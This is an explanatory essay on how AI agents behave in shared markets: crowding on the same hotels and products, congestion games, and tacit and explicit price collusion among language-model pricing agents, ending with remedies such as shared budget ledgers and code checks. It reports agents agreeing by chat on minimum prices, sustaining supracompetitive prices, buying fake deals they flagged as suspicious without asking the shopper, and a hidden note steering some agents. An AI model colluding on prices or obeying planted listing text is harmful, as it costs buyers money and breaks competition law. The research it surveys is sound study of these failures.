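Suppose 100 travellers want a room in Lisbon on the same night, and the city has ten hotels with ten rooms each. Every traveller's agent runs on the same model, reads the same reviews and ranks the hotels in the same order. All 100 agents ask for the top hotel at the same moment. It accepts ten and turns 90 away, while the other nine hotels have 90 empty rooms. Each agent's request was sensible, because it had good reason to think that hotel was the best. If the 90 then try the second hotel, it turns 80 away. If the remaining agents continue down the list in this way, the hotels will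 have refused 450 requests by the time every traveller has a room.

If each agent were equally likely to favour any of the ten hotels, the hotels would turn away only about 12 travellers in the first round, instead of 90. If the agents kept their shared ranking but booked one after another and could see which hotels were full, no hotel would have to refuse anyone. The 90 refusals therefore result from the agents using the same ranking and booking at the same time.

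The 90 refusals are less harmful than they sound, because all 100 travellers eventually get a room and someone has to take the worst hotel under any arrangement. The travellers still lose time, and they lose money if the popular hotel raises its price. If their tastes differ, some may also end up in a hotel that suits them less, because a shared ranking gives the quiet hotel's rooms to whoever books first, who may not be the light sleepers.

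### When a more accurate ranking lowers the total

When many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture", after fields that all grow the same crop. The familiar worry is that one unexpected shock could hit everyone at once. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that a shared algorithm can do harm without any shock, even if it is more accurate than the judgments it replaces.

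Their model has two firms that each hire one candidate, but two travellers who each book one room would fit it too. Each traveller can use a private ranking of the hotels or a shared one. They book in random order, and the second takes the highest hotel on her list that still has a room. The proof needs two conditions:

- When two equally accurate private rankings disagree about first place, the first choice on either list is better, on average, than the second choice on that list.
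- The second traveller does better if the first used a less accurate ranking, because a less accurate first choice leaves better hotels behind.

If both conditions hold, there is always some level of accuracy, above that of the private rankings, at which two travellers who use the shared ranking do worse in total than if both used private ones. At that level, each still does better by using the shared ranking, whatever the other does. The second traveller then takes the second choice from a list that may already have been wrong about its top choice, whereas a private ranking would give her a separate estimate.

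Suppose two travellers are choosing among three hotels with one room left each, and the rooms are worth $300, $200 and $100 to either traveller. Rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard formula in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of hotels it puts in the wrong order. A private ranking puts the best hotel first 57% of the time. If a shared ranking does so 60% of the time, both travellers should adopt it, but their two rooms are then worth a total of about $447 on average, compared with $448 if they use private rankings. The shared ranking causes a loss only if it puts the best hotel first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time, and the loss never exceeds about $2. A more accurate shared ranking makes the travellers better off.

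Later theory also suggests that the loss is limited. According to *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), the option of sharing an algorithm can lower welfare only modestly if firms choose freely whether to adopt it. A shared system that combines many algorithms can match or beat varied rankings, because it draws on as much independent information. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight limit on the loss in a hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk there. But shoppers may be in a weaker position than these firms, because someone using the assistant on her phone may not know which model ranks her hotels or have a practical alternative.

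### Does competition restore variety?

Competition can push people towards different choices. In *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, Raghavan (2024) modelled players who use AI tools to produce content and earn less when others produce the same thing. Players with the same tool can change how often they get each answer, but not how the tool ranks them. He proved that stronger competition increases variety, but not to the level that would be best for the group.

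To see why, suppose two publishers are choosing which travel guide to produce. A Lisbon guide earns $10,000 and a Porto guide $4,000. If both choose Lisbon, they split the $10,000 evenly, so neither wants to switch to Porto. But they would have earned $14,000 together with one guide each. Neither publisher takes into account the $5,000 that its Lisbon guide costs the other.

Raghavan tested the theory by having language models play Scattergories, a word game in which an answer scores only if it is valid and no other player gives it. The best-performing model varied with the amount of competition. By the same logic, an assistant that ranks hotels slightly less well than other assistants, but differently from them, might be more likely to get its user a room.

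That pressure works only if shoppers notice the problem. A traveller whose agent finds the top hotel full can't know that 99 other agents asked for it. Participants in Anthropic's market mostly didn't notice when they had a weaker agent, even though they could compare four outcomes.

### How similar are the agents' choices?

Agents probably make only about 0.4% of online purchases, so their shared preferences can hardly have caused many products to sell out yet. The main studies of those preferences record which product a model picks but don't place actual orders.

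In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and had agents repeatedly choose one of eight products. They shuffled the products' positions to measure how often each model chose each product. In other trials, they also randomly varied prices, ratings, review counts and badges to see what caused the choices. The agents often concentrated on a few products and ignored others. Updating a model could greatly change which products it favoured from the same catalogue, so a seller could lose many of its agent customers without having changed anything.

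The study's market shares are the fraction of runs in which one model selects a product, according to the researchers' poster. They would match shares of real sales only if every shopper used that model and made the same request.

The table shows how one change to a listing would affect a product that an agent otherwise chooses 10% of the time.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
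|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

All three models responded in the same direction, so a shop that awards one badge can shift the choices of many agents at once, even if shoppers use different models. Position mattered too, but the best position varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. The latest version of the study, which covers newer models, still finds strong position biases.

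A test with real listings is a little closer to the market. Search Engine Journal's *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify's Catalog* saved the top 20 results for each of six searches, such as "coffee beans", and asked three Claude models to pick one product 50 times per search. On average, Sonnet 5 picked its favourite 94% of the time, Opus 5 89% and Haiku 4.5 67%. In each search, exactly two of the three models shared a favourite.

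For "water bottle", 84 of the 150 picks were the same bottle, even though Opus never chose it. The catalogue listed it with 447,221 reviews, while the maker's page showed 6,537. Haiku and Sonnet often cited the larger number as their reason for choosing it. Using several models gives only partial protection against this kind of problem, because they all read the same catalogue.

The requests in this test contained only the search words. Real shoppers have budgets and tastes, which should make their agents' choices more varied. But a shopper who just asks for a water bottle gives the agent little more information than this test did.

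Agreement between different companies' models is harder to judge. Latent Space found that all the frontier models it surveyed shared one dominant recommendation in 28 of 161 product categories, or about 17%. Fortune (2025) reported that Bloomberg asked several assistants, including Amazon's Rufus, ChatGPT and Walmart's Sparky, what to buy mom for Christmas, and the top suggestion was a bathrobe. That wouldn't necessarily cause a shortage, because many shops sell bathrobes.

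### When the favourite is a fake

Using a variety of models doesn't always protect shoppers. In the Christmas shopping test that Search Engine Journal published, the nine models overall bought the fake deal on 37% of the trips where it appeared. The rate was 0% for Claude Opus, 16% for Google's top model (Gemini 4 Argon), 22% for OpenAI's top model (GPT-6.1 Sol) and 60% for Claude Haiku.

Suppose 900 shoppers faced that shelf. If they were spread evenly over the nine models, the fake would fool about 334 of them. It would fool 540 if they all used Haiku and none if they all used Opus. A fraudulent seller can take any number of orders, so the shoppers aren't competing with each other, and they would do best if they all used the most resistant model. But a trick that works on a popular model exposes all of its users. The models also had different weaknesses. A hidden note telling agents to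 choose a listing worked only 14 times in 6,156 trips, always on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

In 315 cases, the agents wrote that a deal looked suspicious, but they still bought the fake in 137 of them. They could have asked the shopper first, but they asked only ten questions across the 315 cases, all about the size of a pair of slippers. The agents' choices were concentrated even on shelves without the fake, where a listing with 4.9 stars took 78% of the purchases.

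According to *ИИ-агенты покупают поддельные скидки в 37% случаев* (2026), a Russian report on the test, Slobodan Manić of the publication No Hacks ran it on 14 and 15 November, and the Opus and Haiku models were version 5.5. No money changed hands. Manić called the models directly through OpenRouter, so the test did not include any extra checks in the ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude apps. The 37% measures how these models responded to one kind of bait, not how often real shoppers' agents buy fakes.

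### What happens when agents compete for space

In other experiments, each agent's result depends on what the others choose. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three or four agents repeatedly decided whether to request a resource that could serve only one or two of them. Larger models overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. Three agents competing for one place would have overloaded it 25.9% of the time if each had requested it at random with a probability of one third.

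That benchmark is hard to meet because the game rewarded each agent for its own success. Perfectly rational, selfish players in the three-agent game would each make a request half the time and overload the resource in half the rounds, which is close to the smaller models' figure. The larger models did clearly worse, but other conditions varied between the runs, so model size may not be the cause.

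Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, ran a better-controlled test with 50 agents on GPT-5.4 mini. Each day, every agent chose one of two identical roads. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of agents on that road, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. The researchers varied only the daily message to the agents.

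| Daily message | Average trip |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's times on both roads | 71 minutes |
| The name of yesterday's less crowded road | 64 minutes |
| The same tip, with a warning that many drivers may switch to that road | 95 minutes |

With the warning, about 96% of the agents used the same road. When 47 agents were on one road and three on the other, the 47 took 95 minutes and the three took about 25. Any one of the 47 could have cut its trip to 26 minutes if it alone had switched, but most stayed, apparently because they expected the others to switch. None of the ten groups stopped crowding onto one road within 100 rounds.

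A one-sentence warning caused this failure in otherwise unchanged agents, but the choice of model also mattered. The warning lengthened trips by only about three minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and five for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Turning on reasoning shortened GPT-5.4 mini's trips under the warning to between 70 and 75 minutes. But agents running the newer GPT-6 Luna at its default reasoning setting crowded onto one road even without the warning. The instructions always told agents to consider how others might react, which may have exaggerated the effect.

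Giving agents different information shortened trips. In groups of 20 that received yesterday's times, the average trip took 71 minutes. When five of the 20 got the tip and warning instead, the average fell to 65 minutes because the two sets of agents tended to choose different roads.

With or without the warning, human groups split almost evenly between the roads, and their trips averaged about 62 minutes. Some people regularly followed the tip and others regularly avoided it, which may be why they didn't crowd onto one road. When people shared the roads with agents, they increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44. If hotel booking worked the same way, travellers who used agents would compete for rooms at one hotel, while those who booked for themselves would find rooms at another.

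## Do pricing agents collude, and what decides whether they do?

Sellers' agents can also affect one another without exchanging messages, because each can see what the others charge. An agent that cuts its price may win customers today, but its rivals may cut theirs in response tomorrow. If every agent expects this, they may all keep their prices high, and shoppers pay more. Economists call a price supracompetitive if it is above the level that competition in a single round would produce. Tacit collusion is supracompetitive pricing that lasts without any agreement between the sellers.

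### Why a seller might not undercut

Suppose two online shops sell the same travel adapter, which costs each of them $10. In every round, 100 buyers will each pay up to $20 for one. They all buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal.

If both shops charge $20, each sells 50 adapters and makes a $500 profit. A shop that cuts its price to $19 sells all 100 and makes $900. In a single round, undercutting is the better choice. The other shop has the same reason to go lower still, so the price should end up close to the $10 each adapter costs the shops.

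Repeated rounds change this. Suppose the other shop responds to the cut by charging $10 in every later round, which leaves no profit for anyone. Undercutting then earns $900 once, while staying at $20 earns $500 in every round. Let *d* be what a dollar of profit in the next round is worth today. Staying at $20 is worth

500 + 500*d* + 500*d*² + … = 500 / (1 − *d*)

This is at least $900 if *d* is at least 4/9, or about 44%. With five shops, each earns $200 a round at $20, but a shop that undercuts still earns $900. The threshold then rises to 7/9, or about 78%.

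A shop that changes its prices daily easily passes both thresholds, because even at 10% interest a year, a dollar tomorrow is worth more than 99.9 cents today. It is harder for shops to reach a high price without discussing it and to notice when a rival undercuts them. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula under which the threshold for two shops rises from 44% to about 62% if a price cut goes unnoticed half the time. In the adapter market, a shop would notice a cut at once because it would sell nothing. In real markets, sales also fall for other reasons, so a shop that can't see its rival's price may not know why it lost customers.

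The arithmetic shows that high prices can last, but so can low ones, since a shop gains nothing by charging $20 while its rival charges $10. Only experiments can show which outcome a particular kind of agent reaches.

### How the first language-model sellers behaved

The best-known earlier experiment, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used Q-learning, a method that estimates each price's long-run profit by trial and error. The Q-learning sellers consistently learned to charge prices above the competitive level without communicating. If one seller cut its price, the sellers kept prices low for a while as punishment, then gradually raised them again. But such sellers need long and costly training, and competitors can exploit them easily, so firms seemed unlikely to use them.

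Language models can set prices without special training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) let pairs of GPT-4 agents compete for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices, its own sales and profit, and notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or of the competitor also being a computer.

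The two products in this market differ slightly, so a seller with a higher price keeps some of its buyers. If a seller charges *p* and its rival charges *r*, the seller's sales are

100 × exp(4(2 − *p*)) / [1 + exp(4(2 − *p*)) + exp(4(2 − *r*))]

where exp means "*e* to the power of" and the 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. Each unit costs $1. Competition in a single round would lead to a price of about $1.47, at which each seller earns about $22 a round. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about $1.92 and earn about $34 on each. Starting from the monopoly price, a seller that undercuts can earn about $41 for one round. The agents didn't know the formula and had to learn from their results.

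Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, and how far they rose depended on a few lines in the instructions. Fish and colleagues ran two versions 21 times each, as summarised in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026). The first told the agent to avoid actions that undermine profitability. The second encouraged exploration and mentioned that a price below the competitor's can increase sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices, with profits close to those of a monopoly. Agents given the first version already had the information that lower prices sell more units, so the second version probably drew attention to that fact rather than adding new information.

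In their notes, agents with the high-price instructions wrote more often about avoiding price wars and keeping prices steady, while the others wrote more about undercutting and exploring. To test whether the notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned some runs to an earlier round, replaced an agent's notes with ones that warned of a price war, and let it choose again. The agent then set a substantially higher price. This is good evidence that worry about price wars contributed to the high prices.

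Each agent's price also tended to rise and fall with its rival's previous price, which fits a system of rewards and punishments. But an agent that only copied its rival would produce a similar pattern, so the notes are better evidence of motive. The notes were not always sensible. In slides about the project, Fish and colleagues show an early GPT-4 agent starting a reasonable list of lessons, then breaking off into an invented error message.

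The main results held with GPT-5.2 at a high level of reasoning, but they were weaker when Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the high-price instructions, 76% of the DeepSeek runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the other instructions, only 29% ended above the competitive price, and the average price was below it. So the wording affected both GPT-4 and DeepSeek agents, but with the other instructions GPT-4 agents still kept prices high, while DeepSeek agents mostly competed.

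### The same model with different information

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) changed how pricing agents received information and gave their answers. The agents competed in a market like the one for adapters, where the cheapest seller takes all the sales. Most of the agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash.

In one design, which closely followed that of Fish and colleagues, the agent read the raw record of the last 100 rounds, including its rival's prices, and set a single price every round. In the other design, the agent decided only every 25 or 50 rounds. It read a summary of how much each of its own prices had sold and earned, but did not see the rival's prices. It then gave a probability for each possible price, and software drew each round's price from those probabilities.

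Two agents with raw records kept prices high, and buyers kept 15% of the total gains from trade. Two agents with summaries soon moved close to the competitive price, and buyers kept 95%. In the adapter market, those shares would mean average prices of about $18.50 and $10.50.

These two designs differ in several ways, so the researchers also changed features individually, this time in a market with slightly different products. In the table's index, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

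| Change to the agents with raw records | Effect on the price index |
|---|---|
| Give probabilities instead of one price | Stays near 1 |
| Read a shorter raw record | No reduction |
| Hide the rival's price | Falls by roughly half |
| Summarise the record | Falls by roughly half |
| Hide the rival's price and summarise the record | Falls further |
| Make both changes, give probabilities and decide every 50 rounds | Falls to 0.13 |

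What the agent read therefore mattered much more than the form of its answer. The notes also changed with what it read. With raw records and visible rivals, 96% to 99% of the notes discussed the rival, compared with only 3% to 6% with summaries and hidden rivals. In the second case, the agents wrote mainly about which of their own prices had sold.

The effect sizes are uncertain because each row is based on five runs, and individual runs varied widely. The choice of designs could also have influenced the result. Bichler and colleagues selected the 25-round design partly because it had stayed close to competitive play in trial runs, so its low prices are not very surprising. But they selected the 50-round design partly for its high profits and prices, and agents using it also ended up competing. These agents had the same profit-oriented instructions as those with raw records, so the instructions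 don't explain the difference either.

High prices in this experiment were therefore at least partly a structural failure. Hiding one seller's price from the other changes the information that passes between them, and that alone removed about half the price increase with the same model. Summarising the record, by contrast, is closer to changing the agent's memory. A regulator who knew only that a shop used Gemini 3 Flash, or who read only its instructions, couldn't tell whether to expect high prices.

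### Markets with different kinds of agents

Real competitors are unlikely to set up their agents the same way. When Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that read raw records with one that read summaries and decided every round, the result was not simply halfway between high prices and competitive ones.

In one run, each agent could see the other's price. After about 45 rounds, the agent with raw records settled at the highest price buyers would accept. The other agent matched that price in about two-thirds of rounds and went one step lower in the rest, taking every sale when it did. The undercutting agent earned 66% of the profit in the last 100 rounds, but the first agent never retaliated. Together they earned 98% of what a monopoly would. This doesn't fit the simple theory, in which an undercut seller has to punish its rival to keep prices high.

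In another run, the agent with summaries could not see its rival's price. It learned from its own sales that high prices still worked, because its rival kept charging even more. The rival sometimes cut its price to win back buyers and then raised it again. Hiding the rival's price lowered the average price from 0.356 in the first run to 0.26, which was still well above the competitive price of at most about 0.13.

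Results also varied in markets with more sellers. Three-seller markets that mixed the two kinds of agents ended close to the competitive price. Three agents with raw records repeatedly raised their prices and undercut one another, while four such agents all stayed at the ceiling from round 74. Each of these markets ran only once, so these outcomes are possible, but the runs can't establish how often they occur or whether adding a fourth seller raises prices.

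A language-model agent can raise prices even when its competitor is a very simple program. In one test, the program raised its price one step after a sale and lowered it one step after a round without sales. The agent began matching its price in round 3. Because buyers split between sellers with equal prices, the program kept selling and raising its price, and both prices reached the ceiling by round 21. A more sophisticated program instead stayed just below the agent's high price and took 71% of the profit. After about 200 rounds, the agent gave up its high price, and both prices fell.

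Firms can also profit from using agents that compete. Against four common learning programs, the agent with summaries earned 71% to 72% of the total profit over 2,000 rounds, mostly because it was quicker to find prices below its rivals'. A shop may therefore adopt a language-model agent to undercut slower competitors. If those competitors then adopt one too, the outcome depends on how each shop sets up its agent.

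### What happens with more sellers

Keppo and colleagues tested two to five sellers in the market that Fish and colleagues had used. Their agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Most of the agents were "patient", meaning they were instructed to value the next round's profit at 95% of the current round's. A run ended once all the sellers' prices stayed within 5% of one another for 100 rounds in a row, or after 1,000 rounds. Keppo and colleagues did ten runs for each number of sellers.

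Keppo and colleagues compared every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. By the same demand formula, the competitive price falls to about $1.37 with three sellers, $1.33 with four and $1.31 with five. The last column corrects for this.

| Sellers | Average rounds until the run ended | Average price | Increase over $1.47 | Increase over the competitive price for that many sellers |
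|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195 | $1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 208 | $2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 542 | $1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | Not within 1,000 | $1.51 | 3% | 15% |

With the correction, more sellers still make collusion harder, but less so than it first appears. Four sellers kept prices about as far above the competitive level as two did. With five, prices never settled, but the lowest price in the final round still averaged 15% above that level.

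The number of rounds includes the 100 rounds of stable prices, so two sellers settled on a high price after about 95 rounds, not 195. The rule measures whether prices are close together, not whether they are high, and sellers that competed also met it. The rule is harder for larger groups to meet because every pair of sellers must stay within 5%, and five sellers form ten pairs while two form one.

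Three sellers did best for themselves. Their price of $2.00 is exactly what a monopolist with three such products would charge. It is also a round number, which may have made it easier to agree on without talking.

### Which differences between sellers lower prices

In their other experiments, Keppo and colleagues paired two sellers that differed in one respect. The baseline is the 22% increase that two identical patient agents achieved.

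- When one agent cared only about the current round, the increase fell to 10%.
- When one agent couldn't see its rival's past prices, it fell to 7%.
- When one agent ran on a smaller model with 14 billion parameters, it was still 21%, though the agents took 458 rounds to settle.
- When a Q-learning program replaced one agent, prices never settled. They ended 2% above the competitive level if the program had stopped learning and 8% above it if it was still learning.

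The result on hidden prices supports what Bichler and colleagues found with a different model. The agent that couldn't see its rival's prices settled at $1.60 and didn't respond to attempts to go higher, so the other agent undercut it slightly. In the pair with models of different sizes, the larger model tended to hold a steady price and the smaller one gradually followed, so shoppers can't count on a difference in ability between sellers' agents to protect them.

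The result with Q-learning seems to conflict with the result for the simple program, which followed an agent to the highest price. The likely reason is that the simple program predictably raised its price after every sale, while the Q-learning program often jumped between prices, so the agent couldn't find a pattern to rely on.

In a further test, two patient GPT-5-mini agents charged too much to maximise their own profits. Their average price was $2.31, well above the monopoly price of $1.92. By the demand formula, each would earn about $24 a round at that price, compared with $22 from competing and $34 from charging $1.92. When the same model had to maximise only the current round's profit, it charged about $1.05 and earned almost nothing. The agents seem to have been poor at finding profitable prices in both cases. Calling the high prices "collusion" therefore suggests more skill than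 the agents showed, although buyers pay too much at $2.31 whatever the cause.

### Instructions that improve themselves

A firm might have a model write its agent's instructions. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, had one model review the records of two GPT-5.2 sellers and rewrite the instructions they both used. The model did this three times, after runs in four practice markets.

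Total profit barely changed, because the sellers already charged supracompetitive prices. But their prices became steadier, and each seller's profit came closer to its share of a monopoly's profit. Similar behaviour appeared in four new markets. The advice in the rewritten instructions was to avoid ties, keep a stable discount relative to competitors, and raise prices when competitors' prices rose, with no mention of collusion.

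The test was small, and only the last of the three rewrites made a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.03). The test's design also helped the sellers coordinate, since one model read both sellers' records and gave them the same advice, aimed at raising their combined profit. Two competing hotels would be in this position only if they shared a consultant or a software supplier. The test doesn't show what would happen if each hotel improved its own instructions.

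### When sellers can talk

Agents can coordinate more easily when they can send each other messages. Huang and colleagues let three sellers exchange public messages over ten rounds. Each unit cost the sellers 10, and the seller with the lowest price made the sale. They counted a run as collusive if prices rose steadily or stayed at 15 or more.

This happened in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none of five with advice to value long-term returns, and in three of five when the agents also had a patient, reward-seeking personality. The difference between none and three could easily be chance (*p* = 0.17), so these runs provide little evidence about the effect of personality. They also can't show how much the messages mattered, because the sellers could send them in every run.

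*Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* gave selling agents an optional chat channel and told them only to maximise profit. Models from every major developer repeatedly used the channel to agree on minimum prices, which made their collusion explicit rather than tacit. One agent wrote to another, "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle".

But sellers can also coordinate without messages by means other than price. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, had pairs of agents choose how much of several products to supply. When there were no rules against collusion, half of the 90 runs ended in severe collusion. The researchers measured this partly by how far the sellers had divided the products between them.

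### When platforms and sellers exploit the same weakness

Shopping agents often favour products near the top of a page. A platform can profit from this by selling the top places, and a seller can profit by writing descriptions that appeal to agents. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, argues that the platform and seller can together harm shoppers without communicating or knowing what the other is doing. "Vertical" means they are at different levels of the market, unlike two competing shops.

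For example, a hotel-booking site could try ranking hotels by how much they pay it, find that its revenue rises, and keep doing so. A mediocre hotel could try a new description, find that agents book it more often, and pay the site for a higher ranking. Neither would need to threaten the other to maintain the arrangement, because both would gain from it immediately.

Affonso simulated one platform, six sellers and one shopping agent. The platform and sellers used Q-learning to choose their rankings, payments and descriptions, while prices stayed fixed. The shopping agent was a formula, with biases set to resemble those researchers had measured in language models. Affonso defined the shopper's gain as the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

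| Who learned to exploit the agent | Shopper's average gain | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.303 | – |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

If the two effects had just added up, the loss would have been 17.4%, but it was more than twice that. When the platform ranked by quality, sellers helped shoppers, because the better sellers made more profit per sale and could spend more on their descriptions. When it ranked only by payment, weak sellers could buy the top places, where their descriptions were more effective. In a separate test with fixed rankings, the sellers' efforts harmed shoppers only when the platform ignored quality completely. Shoppers still benefited from those efforts when the ranking was two-thirds based on payment.

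The size of the loss is weak evidence about real shoppers, because the simulated agent gives so little weight to quality. Appearing first adds 1.30 to a product's score, while the best product's quality and price together give it only about 0.05 more than the worst. With the same weights on quality and price but no biases, an agent would choose almost at random, and the shopper would gain about 0.14. That is less than the 0.191 the shopper gains when both the platform and the sellers exploit the biases.

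The shopper does well in the fair market mainly because the platform puts good products first and the agent follows the ranking. Affonso estimates that fixing this position bias would remove nearly 80% of the harm. In this model, though, the fix would leave the shopper worse off unless the agent also gave quality more weight. The simulation better supports Affonso's more general point that when an agent trusts rankings, the shopper's results depend on the platform's reasons for ranking products as it does.

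### What competition law forbids

The two adapter shops would almost certainly be breaking the law if they agreed by email to charge $20, but usually not if each reached that price by watching the other. The US Sherman Act and European Union competition law prohibit agreements that restrict competition, and enforcers look for evidence such as communication between firms or practices that make coordination easier, as Affonso explains. Similar prices alone are not enough evidence, because competitors with the same costs and customers often charge similar prices for innocent reasons.

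This leaves most of the experiments in a legal gap. The agents in Fish and colleagues' experiments never communicated, and their owners' instructions asked only for profit. A case against the auction agents' owners would be easier to prosecute, because the agents set a minimum price by chat and left a written agreement. But if no person at either firm had read that agreement, it would be less clear who had made it. Affonso's platform and sellers are even further from the usual collusion case, because they don't compete with each other.

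Recent rules mainly target software that several competitors share. The US Department of Justice's settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, restricts the use of competitors' private data. Keppo and colleagues think their result on hidden prices supports this approach. But their agents read each other's published prices, which any shop can collect from a rival's website.

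California and New York have also passed laws on pricing software. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing tools that two or more firms use and that draw on competitors' data. It forbids using such a tool as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or pressuring another firm to adopt the tool's prices. A 2025 New York law bars landlords from using software that coordinates rents. Neither law clearly covers two shops whose separate agents learn from public prices to stop undercutting each other.

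Tech Policy Press' *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* notes that much of the debate has concerned data, but that language models raise a problem that doesn't depend on shared data systems. The experiments support this, but they also show why instructions are hard to regulate. Prices were highest when the agent was told to protect its profitability, which is ordinary business advice. Legal risk can also discourage openness. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm that advises clients not to publish information about their pricing algorithms, because regulators could treat the publication as a signal to competitors.

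### Has it happened in a real market?

No one has yet shown tacit collusion between language-model agents in a real market. Firms have only recently begun to use these agents for pricing, and Keppo and colleagues say there isn't yet enough public data to study. Delta Air Lines has announced that generative AI helps set some of its domestic fares, and Fish and colleagues also name Virgin Atlantic as an airline that uses such tools. Neither example shows that the tools raised fares or that competing tools responded to one another.

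The closest field evidence comes from older pricing software. Keppo and colleagues cite a 2024 study of German petrol stations, which found that margins rose only when all the local competitors had adopted algorithmic pricing. This is what we would expect if the programs softened competition, because a station that adopted better software alone should otherwise have gained too. Fish and colleagues cite another study, which found that markups grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing. This is weaker evidence, because a firm can also raise its markup by predicting demand better or by charging different customers different prices.

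To find the effect among airlines, a researcher would need to know when each airline on a route started using an agent, what data that agent could access, and how fares changed after the last competitor adopted one. Fares are public, but for the most part only the airlines and their suppliers know the rest.

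## Which changes to the structure prevent these failures?

Each remedy suits a particular failure. A budget record that every agent could read would probably have prevented the $1,620 Lisbon trip, but it would do nothing about two shops that both charge $20 for an adapter. Most remedies also take time or money, and several create a new way for the system to fail.

### A shared record of the trip

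The simplest way to avoid losing a constraint is to keep it in a record that every agent can read. For the Lisbon trip, the record would hold the $1,500 budget, the wedding at noon on Saturday and the traveller's preference for a quiet room. The Tucson team that Yu and colleagues tested had no such record, and its specialists searched without knowing the budget.

Agents that work at the same time can exceed a budget even if each one reads the record first. Suppose $700 is left. The hotel agent reads that figure and takes a $600 room, while a tour agent reads the same figure and takes a $200 tour. Each choice fits the budget, but together they exceed it by $100. The ledger that Bui and colleagues built prevents this with a lock. When an agent proposes a choice, the software blocks the other agents until it has checked the new total and either recorded or rejected the choice.

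Removing the ledger cut the team's pass rate by nearly ten percentage points. On seven-day trips, the team finished in 72 seconds because its members worked in parallel, while a single agent took 190 seconds. The team used only about 10% more computing time in total and 15% more tokens.

The ledger covers only the budget, repeated venues and the mode of transport. It can't check whether a route makes sense, and Bui and colleagues did not use it for preferences such as "quiet", which a program can't easily check. It also approves spending in the order that agents commit it. If the flight agent commits $1,100 before the hotel agent has looked at any rooms, the ledger accepts this because $1,100 is less than $1,500. The coordinator's suggested budgets reduce this problem but don't remove it.

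One mistake in a shared record can also mislead every agent. If the software enters the wedding as Sunday, all the agents will plan for Sunday and their plans will agree. Keeping the traveller's own words beside each entry would at least let an agent notice the difference.

### A final check in ordinary code

A program can add up prices and compare dates reliably even when the context is long. In *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner*, a rule-based evaluator scores each plan and a refiner edits the parts that scored badly. Removing either one nearly halved the share of plans that passed every rule. The repairs added 30 to 300 seconds per plan.

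Such checks are fairly accurate when the rules are clear. For *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026), two of the researchers reviewed 100 itineraries by hand and found their automatic checker exactly right on 95 of them. The other five involved minor discrepancies, such as a misinterpreted constraint.

Rules about what a shopper doesn't want are harder to write. *SBCO* (2026) describes a system that learns its own checks for travel plans and shopping carts. Its best shopping checks, for missing features and missing coupons, raised no false alarms. But its worst checks looked for surplus items, and 47% to 86% of their alarms were false. A repair program that acted on those alarms would remove things the shopper had asked for. The system also improved little on tasks that required combining coupons, because it never learned a reliable check for them.

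Checking a plan before booking can prevent a bad booking, but it doesn't make the agent better at planning. *TREK* scores trip plans entirely in code. The best of the 15 agents it tested, which ran on GPT-5.6, produced a fully feasible plan for 46.2% of the solvable requests, and the median agent did so for 6.6%. With the median agent, a strict final check would usually leave travellers with no plan to book.

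*VeriTrip* (2026), a benchmark with its own automatic checks, warns against applying its results to real bookings, where prices can change and a room may sell out at any moment. The code therefore has to read the price and availability again just before it pays.

### Booking the Lisbon trip and undoing it

With a shared record and a final check, the booking could go as follows:

1. The software records the limits: $1,500 in total, four nights, and arrival in time for a wedding at noon on Saturday.
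2. The flight agent proposes an $850 flight that leaves on Wednesday at 9 p.m. and lands on Thursday at 8 a.m. The software sets aside $850 and records the arrival time.
3. The hotel agent reads the arrival time and proposes a $600 room for four nights from Thursday. The software sets aside $600, which brings the total to $1,450.
4. The final check reads both prices again, adds any taxes and compares the hotel dates with the ticket. The traveller sees the whole trip and approves it.
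5. The software buys the flight and saves the confirmation number. Then the hotel's website reports that the room has gone.

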